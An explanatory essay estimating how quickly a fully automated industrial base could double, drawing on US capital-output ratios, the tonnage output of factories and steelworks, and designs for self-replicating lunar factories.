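# How fast could machines double? Estimating it from the time factories take to reproduce their own equipment

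## What a factory's self-production time can say about growth

A country's industrial base is its stock of factories, machines, power stations, mines and transport equipment. At present, that stock has a doubling time of decades. How soon could it double if machines did all the work, including making more machines? *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note on the economics of advanced AI, uses "industrial explosion" to mean the growth that might follow once robots can staff the factories that build robots.

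No such economy exists to measure, but we can use existing factories to estimate how fast one would grow, because industry already makes most of what factories consist of: steel, cement, motors, cables and machine tools. A plant's self-production time is the time it needs to make as much equipment as it uses. For example, a factory that uses 500 machine tools and makes 1,000 a year has a self-production time of six months. Most published estimates that start from such figures and assume present-day production methods arrive at about one doubling a year.

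Much of the interest in this number comes from people who study what would happen if one country got far ahead in AI. A lead in AI starts as a lead in software and becomes a lead in power stations, drones or houses only as fast as factories can build them. If two countries have equal industrial bases and one begins automated growth h years before the other, then with a doubling time of T years its industrial base will be 2^(h/T) times as large as its rival's when the rival begins. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a yearly doubling, where a two-year head start means four times the production. With a doubling time of five years, the same head start gives a lead of about 32 per cent, and with a doubling time of thirty years, roughly the pace of recent history, about 5 per cent.

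Whether such a lead would last is a separate dispute. If both countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them stays constant, as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out, so a fourfold lead remains fourfold. The lead widens if the leader reinvests a larger share of its production. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first in a 2026 series of posts based on US national accounts, two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces about twice as much as the one that reinvests half. RAND, the US research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early AI lead that deployment and reinvestment turn into lasting dominance.

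Copying is the main limit on the leader's advantage. Followers can take up technologies that the leader had to invent, which shortens the head start, h. Even with a yearly doubling, a head start of three months puts the leader only 19 per cent ahead. Forethought also expects most manufacturing after the arrival of human-level AI to happen outside the leading country, since most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere.

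### Why the stock grows slowly today

A stock is an amount present at one moment, such as the lathes in a workshop on New Year's Day. A flow is an amount per year, such as the lathes the workshop ships annually. Reinvestment is the part of the flow that goes back into the stock, and it is small today. Binder puts consumption at about four-fifths of production, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

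The reason is that an extra factory is of little use without people to run it, and factories can't make people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that human labour has always complemented machines, so if machines keep being added while the workforce is limited, labour eventually becomes the bottleneck.

Economic history gives some idea of how tight that bottleneck is. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much productivity growth US private business would have lost if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them new tasks. On its preliminary figures, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The gains from better machines would have been limited by the tasks machines could not do, which Jones and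 Tonetti call weak links.

An estimate of how fast machines could double therefore makes a strong assumption, that machines can do every task in the chain. Binder argues that a few tasks that machines can't do would matter less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold, a little over four doublings, before labour ran short again. This assumes that the released workers can learn the remaining task and live where the work is.

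### From a yearly yield to a doubling time

Take a stock of capital worth K. In a year it turns out new capital worth r times K, while a fraction δ of the stock wears out or retires. That fraction is depreciation. If all the new capital joins the stock and starts work at once, the stock changes at the rate

dK/dt = rK − δK = gK, where g = r − δ.

A stock that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially: K(t) = K(0) × e^(gt). It doubles when e^(gt) = 2, which takes ln 2 / g years, or about 0.69/g. Because g is a continuous rate, the stock doubles every year if g is 0.69 and grows by a factor of 2.7 every year if g is 1.

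If only a share s of the new capital goes back into the stock, the growth rate falls to g = sr − δ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple example that ignores wear and counts growth in two-year steps. In it, automated factories could copy themselves every two years if they did nothing else. If three-quarters of them make factories and the rest make other goods, the stock grows by 75% per step and doubles in about two and a half years.

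Payback time is 1/r, the time equipment takes to produce its own value. The stock of equipment can double sooner than that if new equipment is put to work as it is made. Suppose equipment produces its own value in a year and never wears out. If the owner stores all the new equipment and installs it at the end of the year, the stock doubles in 12 months. If the owner installs new equipment at the end of each month, equipment made in January is producing by February, and the stock doubles in 8.7 months. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in 0.69 years, or 8.3 months.

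Several published estimates omit this step. Forethought reasons that if a $1 billion factory makes $1 billion of value a year, the capital stock could double in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly considers a $100,000 robot that returns 200 per cent a year, and treats its six-month payback period as the time needed to double the number of robots. With continuous reinvestment and no further wear, the formula gives 4.2 months. Simple payback therefore gives the more cautious estimate, and it may be more accurate when new equipment waits months before it starts work, though such delays need a separate formula.

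Wear lengthens the doubling time, and it matters most for slow plants. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 per cent. A stock made up half of equipment at 15 per cent and half of structures at 3 per cent loses 9 per cent a year, and the formula then gives these results:

| Payback time | Yearly yield (r) | Doubling time without wear | Doubling time with 9 per cent wear |
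|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 200 per cent | 4.2 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 year | 100 per cent | 8.3 months | 9.1 months |
| 2 years | 50 per cent | 16.6 months | 20.3 months |
| 5 years | 20 per cent | 3.5 years | 6.3 years |

At this rate of wear, the payback time and the doubling time are equal at about 3.4 years. Equipment with a shorter payback time doubles in less than that time, while equipment with a longer one takes more than its payback time to double. Once wear equals yield, all output goes into replacing worn equipment and the stock stops growing.

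### Value, mass and number of machines

Value is the most common measure. It compares the price of a plant's buildings and equipment with the price of what the plant produces in a year, so an estimator can add up furnaces, software and forklifts. National statistics cover it well. But prices reflect today's wages, profits and scarcities, and Binder expects full automation to change them drastically. Value also counts output such as shoes, which factories can't use as equipment.

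Measuring self-production time by mass avoids the need for prices, because it compares the tonnes of equipment in a plant with the tonnes the plant produces each year. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* includes a design for an aluminium smelting pot, the steel-shelled vessel in which electric current separates the metal from its ore. The pot weighs about 202 tonnes with its foundation and molten contents, and it yields about 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, so it produces its own weight in about three months. But this measure treats a tonne of concrete the same as a tonne of microchips, which takes vastly more equipment to make.

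When a factory makes the type of machine it runs on, the most direct method is to count machines. If 100 robots build 100 robots in a month, the self-production time is a month. This count leaves out the building, the power supply and the suppliers of parts. Self-production time also differs from a sales trend, because a small industry can grow for some years much faster than its own products could reproduce it. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that makers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and about 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. The humanoid trend starts from a tiny base and depends on human workers and factories in the rest of the economy.

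None of the three measures shows whether a plant makes the parts and materials needed to reproduce itself. A machine system's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. The smelting pot has very low closure, because only about four of its 202 tonnes are aluminium and the rest is mostly concrete, carbon blocks, steel, firebrick and molten salts. Although the pot produces its own weight in aluminium every three months, it could not produce a second pot without outside suppliers. Adding a steelworks, a cement plant and a carbon works would raise closure, but the system would then have to reproduce their equipment too. As long as closure stays below 100 per cent, every doubling of the system also doubles what it must bring in from outside.

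### Which way each figure bounds the answer

The time a factory takes to reproduce its own equipment sets an upper limit on how fast the whole system can grow, provided the system cannot do without that factory. Suppose a factory's lathes can make an equal number of lathes in a month. If every new lathe stayed there and made more lathes, the stock would double about every three weeks. But motor factories, foundries and chip plants need lathes too. If three-quarters of the new lathes go to them, the lathe factory's stock doubles about every twelve weeks, and a system whose parts all grow at the same rate can grow no faster. Giving the other factories fewer lathes would only slow their growth.

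*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* derives the same limit for a whole economy. It uses a table whose entries give the amount of one sector's output needed to expand another sector by one unit. The maximum growth rate is 1 divided by the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much of one another's output the sectors need overall. This eigenvalue is the economy's payback time, and it is at least as long as any sector's own payback time.

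How close this ceiling is to the actual maximum growth rate depends on which type of plant it is calculated from. The same post models a US economy in which robots and computers replace workers and plants run at emergency levels. In that economy, machine shops take 0.052 years, or 19 days, to do the machine-shop work needed, directly and through suppliers, to build an equal set of machine shops. Judging by that figure alone, the economy could double every 13 days, but its actual maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, which means doubling in about seven months. In a version that runs on solar electricity, power generation has a self-production time of 1.57 years, so the economy cannot double in less than 13 months. The full calculation gives about 17 months.

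If something indispensable has a long self-production time, growth with that technology must be slow, whatever other industries can do. A short self-production time for a machine shop is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that machine shops would not be the obstacle.

Counting the whole supply chain removes most of this slack. The result is the maximum balanced growth rate, or von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together when all output is reinvested and production methods stay fixed. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* adds that an economy growing as fast as it can would approach this rate in the long run, whatever mix of industries it started with. A real economy grows more slowly than this maximum when people consume part of the output, or while its mix of industries is unsuited to fast growth, with too many restaurants and too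 few foundries, for example.

Better methods can raise both ceilings. Some improvements need no new science. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* notes that production sectors pay for offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems only because they employ people, so automated production could do without them. Other improvements come from redesigning equipment. Today's silicon solar panels take about a year to generate the energy that went into making them. *Part 4* estimates that a thin-film system built to last a single year, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, would take about ten days, though parts of that design have not yet reached commercial scale. Forethought reckons that if robots become twice as easy to make, they also multiply twice as fast.

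Binder calls the fixed-methods rate conservative for this reason. That is fair as a statement about the ceiling, although fast growth would also push mines into poorer ore, which would raise the equipment needed per tonne of metal. Actual growth can still be lower than the fixed-methods rate, because a country that consumes most of what its machines produce can stay far below the ceiling with any technology.

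## Estimating the doubling time from capital-output ratios

Self-production time is easiest to estimate in money, because national statisticians publish the necessary figures. The capital-output ratio is the value of a sector's buildings and equipment divided by the value of what it produces in a year. A sector with $200 billion of buildings and equipment and $100 billion of yearly output has a ratio of 2, so it takes two years to produce output worth as much as its capital.

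The estimate starts with a sector's capital stock at current replacement cost, which is what its buildings and equipment would cost at this year's prices, less an allowance for age. Adding up original purchase prices instead would mix 1995 dollars with 2023 dollars. Dividing the sector's output for the year by this stock gives the yearly yield. Subtracting the depreciation rate gives the growth rate, and dividing 0.69 by the growth rate gives the doubling time.

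For the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, publishes all the data the formula requires. Its fixed assets accounts give each industry's capital stock and depreciation, and its industry accounts give value added and gross output. Arora (2026), the bureau's director, writes that analysts can use the fixed assets data to study, among other things, an industry's potential to surge production. BEA's *Industry Fixed Assets* defines capital broadly, so anything producers use for a year or more can count, including software and even the creation of a song.

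### The estimate for US manufacturing

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, applies this method to US manufacturing in 2022, when the sector produced $2.6 trillion of value added with $5.4 trillion of capital. The note mistakenly prints "billion" instead of "trillion" for both amounts; CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a reprint of BEA data, puts the capital stock at $5,464 billion. The error cancels out in the ratio of capital to value added, which is 2.1, hence the note's conclusion that the capital could double in "about two years".

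A summary table in the same note inverts the formula, dividing value added by capital. The result, 0.48, is the yearly yield. Anyone who read it as a doubling time in years would conclude that manufacturing could double in under six months.

The payback time is about 2.1 years. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time before wear is 0.69 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. A reasonable figure for wear is the average depreciation rate for all private capital other than housing. In FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, that capital was worth $35.9 trillion in 2024 (*Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*) and depreciated by $3.19 trillion, or 8.9 per cent, that year (*Current-Cost Depreciation of Fixed Assets*). Subtracting 9 per cent from the yield of 48 per cent leaves a growth rate of 39 per cent a year and a doubling time of 1.8 years. The corrections for reinvestment and wear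 nearly cancel, so "about two years" is close to right.

The calculation treats all $2.6 trillion as available for new capital, although much of it currently goes on wages. Forethought puts human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing capital. If half of value added went to workers who spent it on consumption, the yield would fall to 24 per cent and the doubling time would rise to 4.6 years. The estimated doubling time is therefore short mostly because the calculation assumes that labour costs nothing.

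Forethought adjusts its two-year estimate in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth, but Forethought considers this a small factor because builders in a hurry have finished very ambitious factories in less than a year. Robots would also cost money, though probably less than human workers, and Forethought expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh that cost. Finally, it thinks better management by highly capable AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. That would reduce two years to between six months and one year, which is how Forethought arrives at "roughly 1 year or less".

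The management factor has the largest effect on the estimate and the weakest support. It comes from studies finding that the best workers are about twice as productive as average, and the best firms about three times. Multiplying these would give six, which Forethought reduces to between two and four because new factories are hard to build quickly. But the best firms may also have newer machines, better sites or stronger brands, which better management can't provide straight away. Faster workers also don't raise output where the machine sets the pace. Forethought calls the note rough, and its conclusions vary. The main text suggests a doubling time on the order of a year, while the end of the appendix, which also considers how quickly a robot could pay for itself, suggests a few years.

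### Gross output or value added

The output measure affects the result more than most other choices. Materials and services from other firms make up roughly three-fifths of US manufacturers' sales, so the manufacturers' gross output is about two and a half times their value added. Using gross output, about $6.5 trillion, instead of value added shortens the payback time from 2.1 years to ten months.

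That is too short because it counts suppliers' output but not their capital. Suppose a car plant has $50 million of capital and sells $100 million of cars a year, after buying $60 million of steel, parts and power. Measured by gross output, the plant pays back its capital in six months. But if its suppliers need $180 million of capital to provide that $60 million of inputs, the whole chain uses $230 million of capital to produce $100 million of cars a year, so its payback time is 2.3 years.

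Using value added gives a closer estimate. The plant adds $40 million of value a year with $50 million of capital, which implies a doubling time of 1.25 years. This is still too short, because the plant's suppliers need more capital per dollar of output than the plant does. A sector's value added gives the correct doubling time for the whole supply chain only if its suppliers have the same capital-output ratio.

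*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* divides capital by gross output, which is sound because its input-output table accounts separately for suppliers and their capital. A calculation for a single sector doesn't account for suppliers separately, so value added is the safer measure.

### What to count as capital

Although Forethought calls the $5.4 trillion physical capital, BEA's total includes software and past research. The chemical industry, for example, held $1,488 billion of fixed assets in 2022, more than the machinery, vehicle, primary metal and fabricated metal industries combined, and drug research probably accounts for a large part of that. A second factory making the same drug needs more vats but no new clinical trials, so an estimate of how fast industry could copy its existing plants should leave research out.

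The writer Dror Poleg, using BEA data, calculates that intellectual property made up 15.1 per cent of private non-housing capital in 2024 but 41.5 per cent of its depreciation. Removing it lowers average depreciation from 8.9 to about 6 per cent. Manufacturers do a lot of research, so intellectual property is probably more than 15 per cent of their capital. If it were one-third, removing it would shrink manufacturing's capital to $3.6 trillion and its payback time to 1.4 years. The Federal Reserve's *FRB Estimates of Manufacturing Investment, Capital Stock, and Capital Services* are an alternative that leaves out research and covers thirty categories of equipment, five of structures and one of software.

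Leaving out buildings as well shortens the estimate further. If equipment makes up a third of the original total, it pays for itself in about eight months. This figure would apply while existing factories had empty floor space, but after that each new production line would need a building too.

Counting other assets lengthens the estimated doubling time. Fixed assets exclude inventories, but a new factory has to fill its shelves and pipelines before it can run steadily. Inventories worth six weeks of sales would add about $0.75 trillion to manufacturing's capital. Factories also rely on roads, water systems and publicly owned power plants. *Part 1* includes the public infrastructure that industry uses, which raises its estimate of capital in the whole economy from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The same proportional increase would raise manufacturing's capital to $6.8 trillion. The Federal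 Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2025) show about $21 trillion of government-owned assets in 2024, but counting all of them would be too much because they include schools and weapons.

The accounts also exclude land. That makes sense for an estimate of how fast industry can reproduce its equipment, since factories don't make land, but a shortage of suitable sites could still slow expansion.

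The table applies each choice separately to the 2022 figures. For comparability, it assumes 9 per cent wear throughout.

| Choice | Capital, $ trillion | Yearly output, $ trillion | Payback time, years | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added, all fixed assets | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Gross output instead of value added | 5.4 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Without intellectual property (if one-third of the total) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
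| Equipment only (if one-third of the total) | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| With six weeks of inventories | 6.15 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| With a share of public infrastructure | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

### Old plants and new ones

BEA's stocks are net, meaning they deduct the value an asset has lost with age. A gross stock would value each machine at the price of a new one until its owner scraps it. For example, if machines last twenty years, lose a twentieth of their original value each year and are evenly spread across ages, the net stock is half the gross stock.

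Both Forethought and *Part 1* use net stocks. This makes growth look too fast if an old machine produces as much as a new one, because copying a factory full of ten-year-old machines means paying for new ones. In the simple case above, the $5.4 trillion of manufacturing capital would cost $10.8 trillion to copy. The payback time would be 4.2 years and the doubling time about 2.9 years. Wear would barely slow this growth, since few machines in such a fast-growing stock would be old enough to scrap. The real gap is probably smaller, because old machines break down more often and work more slowly.

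New plants may also be more productive than average. Forethought estimates that a firm two standard deviations above average productivity is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average firm. If output per dollar of capital rose by a factor of 1.7, manufacturing's doubling time would fall from 1.8 years to just under one. The best data would be the full construction cost and steady yearly output of a recently built plant, but firms seldom publish both, and the first plant of a new design often costs more than later copies.

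### Machinery, vehicles, metals and electricity

Averages for all manufacturing combine very different industries, such as machine tools and baking. CEIC reports how much capital each industry held at the end of 2023, and we can use this to calculate how much each would have to produce to double its capital in a year. The last column assumes wear of 9 per cent for manufacturers and 3 per cent for electric power, because most of a utility's capital is long-lived structures, for which *Part 1* puts depreciation at around 3 per cent.

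| Industry | Capital, $ billion | Yearly output needed for a one-year doubling, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 341 | 267 |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 375 | 294 |
| Primary metals | 256 | 200 |
| Fabricated metal products | 288 | 226 |
| Electric power | 2,915 | 2,108 |

Measured by gross output, vehicle makers pass this test easily. US plants build about 10 million cars and trucks a year, which at $40,000 each comes to $400 billion, not counting sales by parts makers. Machinery and metal producers also sell more than the table requires. Manufacturing as a whole fails the harder test of value added, because in 2022 it produced only about 60 per cent of the amount it would have needed.

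Electric power is far slower. Americans buy about 4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year at an average of 12 or 13 cents each, so the industry takes in about $500 billion a year. Even measured by gross output, the industry needs nearly six years to earn back the value of its capital and about five years to double it.

An automated economy would not necessarily need five years to double. Machinery makers and construction firms build the generators that power companies use, so a growing economy could put more of its factories to work on power stations, regardless of what the stations earned from selling electricity. The limit on growth is the amount of electricity needed to build a power station, both directly and through suppliers, which the price of electricity doesn't measure.

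Still, the high cost of power stations adds to the capital that other industries need. If making a dollar's worth of machinery takes 5 cents' worth of electricity, then at nearly $6 of capital per dollar of yearly electricity sales, it requires about 29 cents of power-industry capital. This adds about three and a half months to the payback time for machinery. An industry that uses four times as much electricity per dollar of output, as some metal producers do, would need more than a dollar of power-industry capital per dollar of yearly sales.

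### Objections to measuring capital in money

Prices can change while the machines stay the same. The price index for new factory buildings in FRED's *Private fixed investment in structures* rose 23 per cent, from 120 in 2021 to 148 in 2022. Over the same year, the value of all private capital other than housing rose 12 per cent, according to FRED, far more than the amount of capital could have grown.

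General inflation has little effect on the ratio, because it raises the prices of output and capital together. The ratio is distorted when capital goods and other products rise in price at different rates. If buildings make up a third of a factory's capital, a 23 per cent rise in their price lengthens its payback time by about 8 per cent, provided other prices stay the same. This error is small compared with the differences between rows in the table of choices.

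Output that can't serve as capital, such as shoes, is harder to deal with. Using the ratio means assuming that a shoe factory's resources could make lathes at the same yield. This is nearly true for machinery makers. For the whole economy, an input-output calculation avoids most of the problem, because it tracks what each industry needs, and changing a good's price alone doesn't affect the calculated growth rate.

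Some economists object that the value of capital depends on interest rates and profits, so it can't serve as an independent measure of how much capital there is. This was one of the main issues in the Cambridge capital controversy of the 1950s and 1960s. BEA partly answers this objection by adding up past investment, converting it to current prices and deducting depreciation, so a factory doesn't count as more capital just because it had a profitable year.

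However, the prices of capital goods include financing costs. *Part 1* gives the example of a factory that takes two years to build. With a 5 per cent cost of capital, the wait adds about 10 per cent to the factory's effective cost. In an economy growing by 40 per cent a year, the same wait would roughly double that cost. Ratios from today's accounts therefore understate how much slow construction would hold back a fast-growing economy.

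Profits can distort output as well. In Ireland, multinational companies report profits earned largely elsewhere, which makes output look very high relative to the country's capital. *Part 1* excludes Ireland from its international median for this reason. Patents and brands similarly raise an industry's value added without making its plants any better at producing equipment.

The ratio also reflects today's wages, and full automation would change both the capital and output figures. If labour accounts for half of manufacturing's value added and becomes free, competition could push the $2.6 trillion down to $1.3 trillion for the same physical output. Machines and buildings would get cheaper too, because people make them. If their prices also halved, the payback time would still be 2.1 years. A 30 per cent fall would raise it to 2.9 years, and a 60 per cent fall would lower it to 1.7. The size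 of the fall depends on how much labour goes into capital goods, including the labour of all their suppliers, compared with other products.

Firms would also change what they buy. High wages give them a reason to install labour-saving equipment and buildings that last for decades. If robot labour were cheap and rapid growth made capital scarce, they would do better with simpler, shorter-lived equipment and more labour to operate it. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* models these changes along with several others and gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling, roughly twice as fast as the estimate in *Part 1*.

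## Estimating it from the mass of equipment and output

Measuring factories in tonnes avoids most of the trouble with prices. Suppose a plant has M tonnes of equipment and turns out Q tonnes a year, of which a share u could serve as equipment. Its self-production time in years is

M / (u × Q).

A plant with 1,000 tonnes of machines and 5,000 tonnes of yearly output produces the weight of its machines in 0.2 years. If only two-fifths of that output can be used to build machines, the self-production time is half a year. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is again 0.69 times the self-production time, ignoring wear.

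M and Q can come from catalogues and production reports. Estimating the share u takes judgement, because it depends on what other plants could do with the output. Quick estimates often leave u out, which means assuming that everything the plant makes is equipment.

Engineers who plan industry for the Moon have long measured equipment and output by mass, because the Moon has no wages or market prices and getting equipment there is a large part of the expense. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) put launches to low Earth orbit at about $10,000 a kilogram and allowed four kilograms in orbit for every kilogram landed. At those rates, launch costs for landing 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon would be about $4 billion.

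*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recounts an example in which a 100-tonne lunar plant has to make a million tonnes of solar cells. Without copying itself, the plant would need 6,000 years. That implies an output of about 167 tonnes a year, or its own weight roughly every seven months. If it could make more of its own equipment at the same rate, and switched to solar cells near the end, the job would take about six years.

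### A casting press, a car plant and a steelworks

A die-casting press forces molten aluminium into a steel mould, and the largest presses make whole sections of a car's underbody in one shot. *The Future of Die Casting Is Here*, the catalogue of the Italian maker IDRA, lists a 470-tonne press that injects up to 131 kilograms of metal at a time. According to *Fiorenzo Dioni and Richard Oberle* (2024), the European Patent Office's profile of two of the engineers behind these presses, one press can inject over 100 kilograms every 120 seconds and make 500 castings in three eight-hour shifts. That is about 50 tonnes a day, so a 470-tonne press puts out its own weight in nine or ten days.

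The press also needs other equipment around it. Electric Motor News reports that the carmaker Xiaomi's whole casting cluster weighs 1,050 tonnes, about 40 per cent more than IDRA's press of similar clamping force. Workers or robots trim surplus metal off each casting and send it back to the oven. With 40 per cent more equipment and a third of each shot trimmed off, the time needed to cast the equipment's own mass rises to about 20 days. Actual output may be lower. Greco, who writes a newsletter on large castings, reports that the carmaker Dongfeng plans 200,000 units a year from two presses. If a unit is one casting, each press makes 274 a day, which raises the time to about five weeks.

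The press consists largely of steel, including plates 3.6 metres across and bars 45 centimetres thick, along with pumps, motors and controls. The thin aluminium car parts it makes can't replace any of these, so u is close to zero for copying the press. Smaller presses cycle faster but have the same limitation. Some manufacturers, such as Fanuc, use their own machines to make more of them, but IDRA gets its parts mostly from a network of Italian suppliers. The engineering consultancy Munro & Associates reports that IDRA can build six presses at once, with lead times under 12 months.

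A car plant handles far more weight. At Xiaomi's factory in Beijing, over 700 robots work around the clock and a car leaves the line every 76 seconds, according to Yang, Liu and Li (2025), in *Xiaomi revolutionizes production with 76-sec car roll out*. This is the line's maximum rate, according to The News Wheel's *Xiaomi’s Beijing Plant Produces One EV Every 76 Seconds at Full Speed*. At that rate, the plant would make 415,000 cars a year, weighing 830,000 tonnes at two tonnes each.

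Carmakers don't usually publish the weight of their equipment, so any figure for it is a guess. If it is 50,000 tonnes, the plant produces that weight of cars in about three weeks. If buildings cover half of the 718,000-square-metre site and weigh a tonne per square metre, they add 359,000 tonnes, and the time rises to six months. Greco notes that Xiaomi made 100,000 cars in its first 230 days, which is 38 per cent of the maximum rate. At that pace, the plant would need more than fifteen months to produce the combined weight of its equipment and buildings.

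Much of a car's weight arrives at the plant as steel, glass, tyres and battery materials, so counting the whole car as the plant's output also repeats the mistake of using gross output while leaving out the suppliers' capital.

For a steelworks, u is much higher, since steel is the main material in most heavy machinery. Suppose a works makes 3 million tonnes a year with 300,000 tonnes of furnaces, rolling mills, cranes and steel framing. It produces the weight of this equipment in about five weeks. If the guess for the equipment's weight is too low by a factor of three, the time is still under four months. However, the works sells plate and bar, which other plants still have to turn into rolling mills and other equipment.

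| Plant | Equipment, tonnes | Output, tonnes a year | Time to put out its own weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casting press alone | 470 | 18,250 | 9 days |
| Press with surrounding equipment, after trimming | 660 | 12,200 | 20 days |
| Car plant, equipment only | 50,000 | 830,000 | 3 weeks |
| Car plant with buildings | 409,000 | 830,000 | 6 months |
| Steelworks | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 5 weeks |

### Adding up a chain of machines

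*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) applies the same measure to single machines and calls it "own mass production time". A 25-tonne machine that makes thin steel pipe takes two days to produce its own weight, running 20 hours a day. A machine that rolls steel plate also takes two days, while machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days.

A piece of metal usually has to pass through several machines, and their times add up. To deliver one tonne of parts a day, a stage with a time of two days needs two tonnes of machinery, and one with a time of five days needs another five. Shubov expects the metal to pass through about five machines and robotic assemblers, for a total of 12 to 20 days. If nuts are 2 per cent of the finished weight, even the slowest nut machine adds only half a day.

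This total covers shaping and assembling metal but not producing it. The aluminium smelting pot described earlier takes about 91 days to produce its own weight. Shubov puts the electricity for simple aluminium smelting at 80 megajoules per kilogram, so producing a kilogram a day requires a steady 0.93 kilowatts. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, the upper end for large nuclear designs meant for space, the power station adds about 19 days. Shaping, smelting and power together take roughly four months, of which shaping is about an eighth. This estimate excludes mines, buildings and chip plants.

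Shubov proposes a colony that people would operate on site or from Earth. It would make simple parts locally and import complicated ones. Shubov does not calculate a doubling time for the whole factory, and says only that a doubling time under a year would let such a colony grow large within two decades.

### Factories designed to copy themselves on the Moon

The most detailed early design came from a 1980 NASA summer study. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would mine lunar soil, extract metals, cast and machine parts, and assemble a copy of itself in one year.

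That year was an assumption. The team chose 100 tonnes because NASA could plausibly land that much and because some of the equipment would scale badly below that size, and it chose one year for similar reasons. It then estimated that producing 100 tonnes a year would require between 63 and 146 tonnes of equipment. The range is wide mainly because the weight of the chemical plant was so uncertain. This puts the self-production time between 0.6 and 1.5 years, if the team's estimates for each part of the factory, which it called crude, are sound.

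These are also working years. The study's growth table counts each one as two calendar years, so one copy a year means one every two calendar years. According to the text, output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years", but in the table these are working years, so it takes twenty calendar years. Reaching that output also requires the factories to help build one another, so that new equipment starts work before a whole copy is complete. The stock then grows by a factor of about 2.7 each working year, as the formula for continuous reinvestment predicts. If each factory works only on its own copy, output after ten working years is 51,200 tonnes a year.

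The study's appendix on making parts, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, shows how much slower a complete factory is than a plant that makes one product. It cites a design for a 111-tonne lunar plant that would spin 9,100 tonnes of fibreglass a year, or its own weight every four and a half days. The seed factory would need a year to make its own weight because it has to make about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. The team did not prove that the factory could make all of them. Just listing and checking the parts would probably have taken tens of thousands of hours.

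Other designs relied on Earth for the parts that are hardest to make. Freitas and Gilbreath cite studies in which space factories made 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed and imported the remaining "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics and ball bearings. The *Space Studies Institute Lunar Systems Workshop* (2017) describes a system that could make 95 per cent of its own mass in 90 days but would import computers and the precision components of machine tools. Importing these parts probably explains some of its speed.

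Metzger and colleagues also start with imports. Their first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metals refinery, robots and eight 3D printers. Each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour and has power 70 per cent of the time, so its yearly output is

0.5 × 8,760 × 0.7 = 3,066 kilograms,

or about 3.1 tonnes. All eight make 24.5 tonnes, which gives a self-production time of just under four months. But the first lunar-made equipment would consist of poor alloys and weigh 2.5 times as much as the original, which raises the time to about nine months.

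In the model, each generation of equipment works for two years and then retires. In that time the first set makes 49 tonnes of parts, enough for two and a half of the heavier sets, so the number of sets doubles about every 18 months. Once lunar materials match those from Earth, the same calculation gives a doubling time of nine months. Both figures leave out the extra robots and construction equipment that the model also requires.

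The result depends heavily on printing speed. Metzger and colleagues call 0.5 kilograms an hour a high estimate, since commercial machines then managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the slower speeds, a generation might have to run for ten years, so they suggest casting many of the parts instead. They also say a 300-kilogram printer working at 0.1 kilograms an hour would take "about 3 months" to print its own weight, but with power 70 per cent of the time it works out at nearly six. The amount of sunlight also matters a great deal, because its effect compounds. When they cut the share of time with power from 70 to 40 per cent, the industry ended up less than a tenth as large.

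Freitas and Merkle suggest that a typical industrial park or machine shop on Earth may have a replication time "on the order of months to a year". They give no calculation for this range, but they plot replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, and say that several large designs lie close to the trend. The chart spans nearly 20 orders of magnitude, so a design can appear close to the trend and still differ from it by a large factor. Their formula gives about ten years for a 100-tonne machine, ten times the figure for NASA's lunar factory. Freitas's earlier design for a 443-tonne space probe had a replication time of 54 years. The range for industrial parks is best read as an informed guess, though it agrees fairly well with the estimates in money.

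### What weight hides

Chips weigh very little, but making them takes a lot of equipment. Electronics account for about 390 kilograms of Metzger's 7.7-tonne set, or 5 per cent. Before the lunar industry can make its own chips, it has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment, about ten times the weight of the original set, to put up dust-free laboratories. NASA's team was more optimistic, allowing 7 tonnes for the whole chip-making plant, according to Freitas and Merkle. A single lithography machine for today's most advanced chips weighs more than 100 tonnes, although a lunar factory could make do with much cruder chips.

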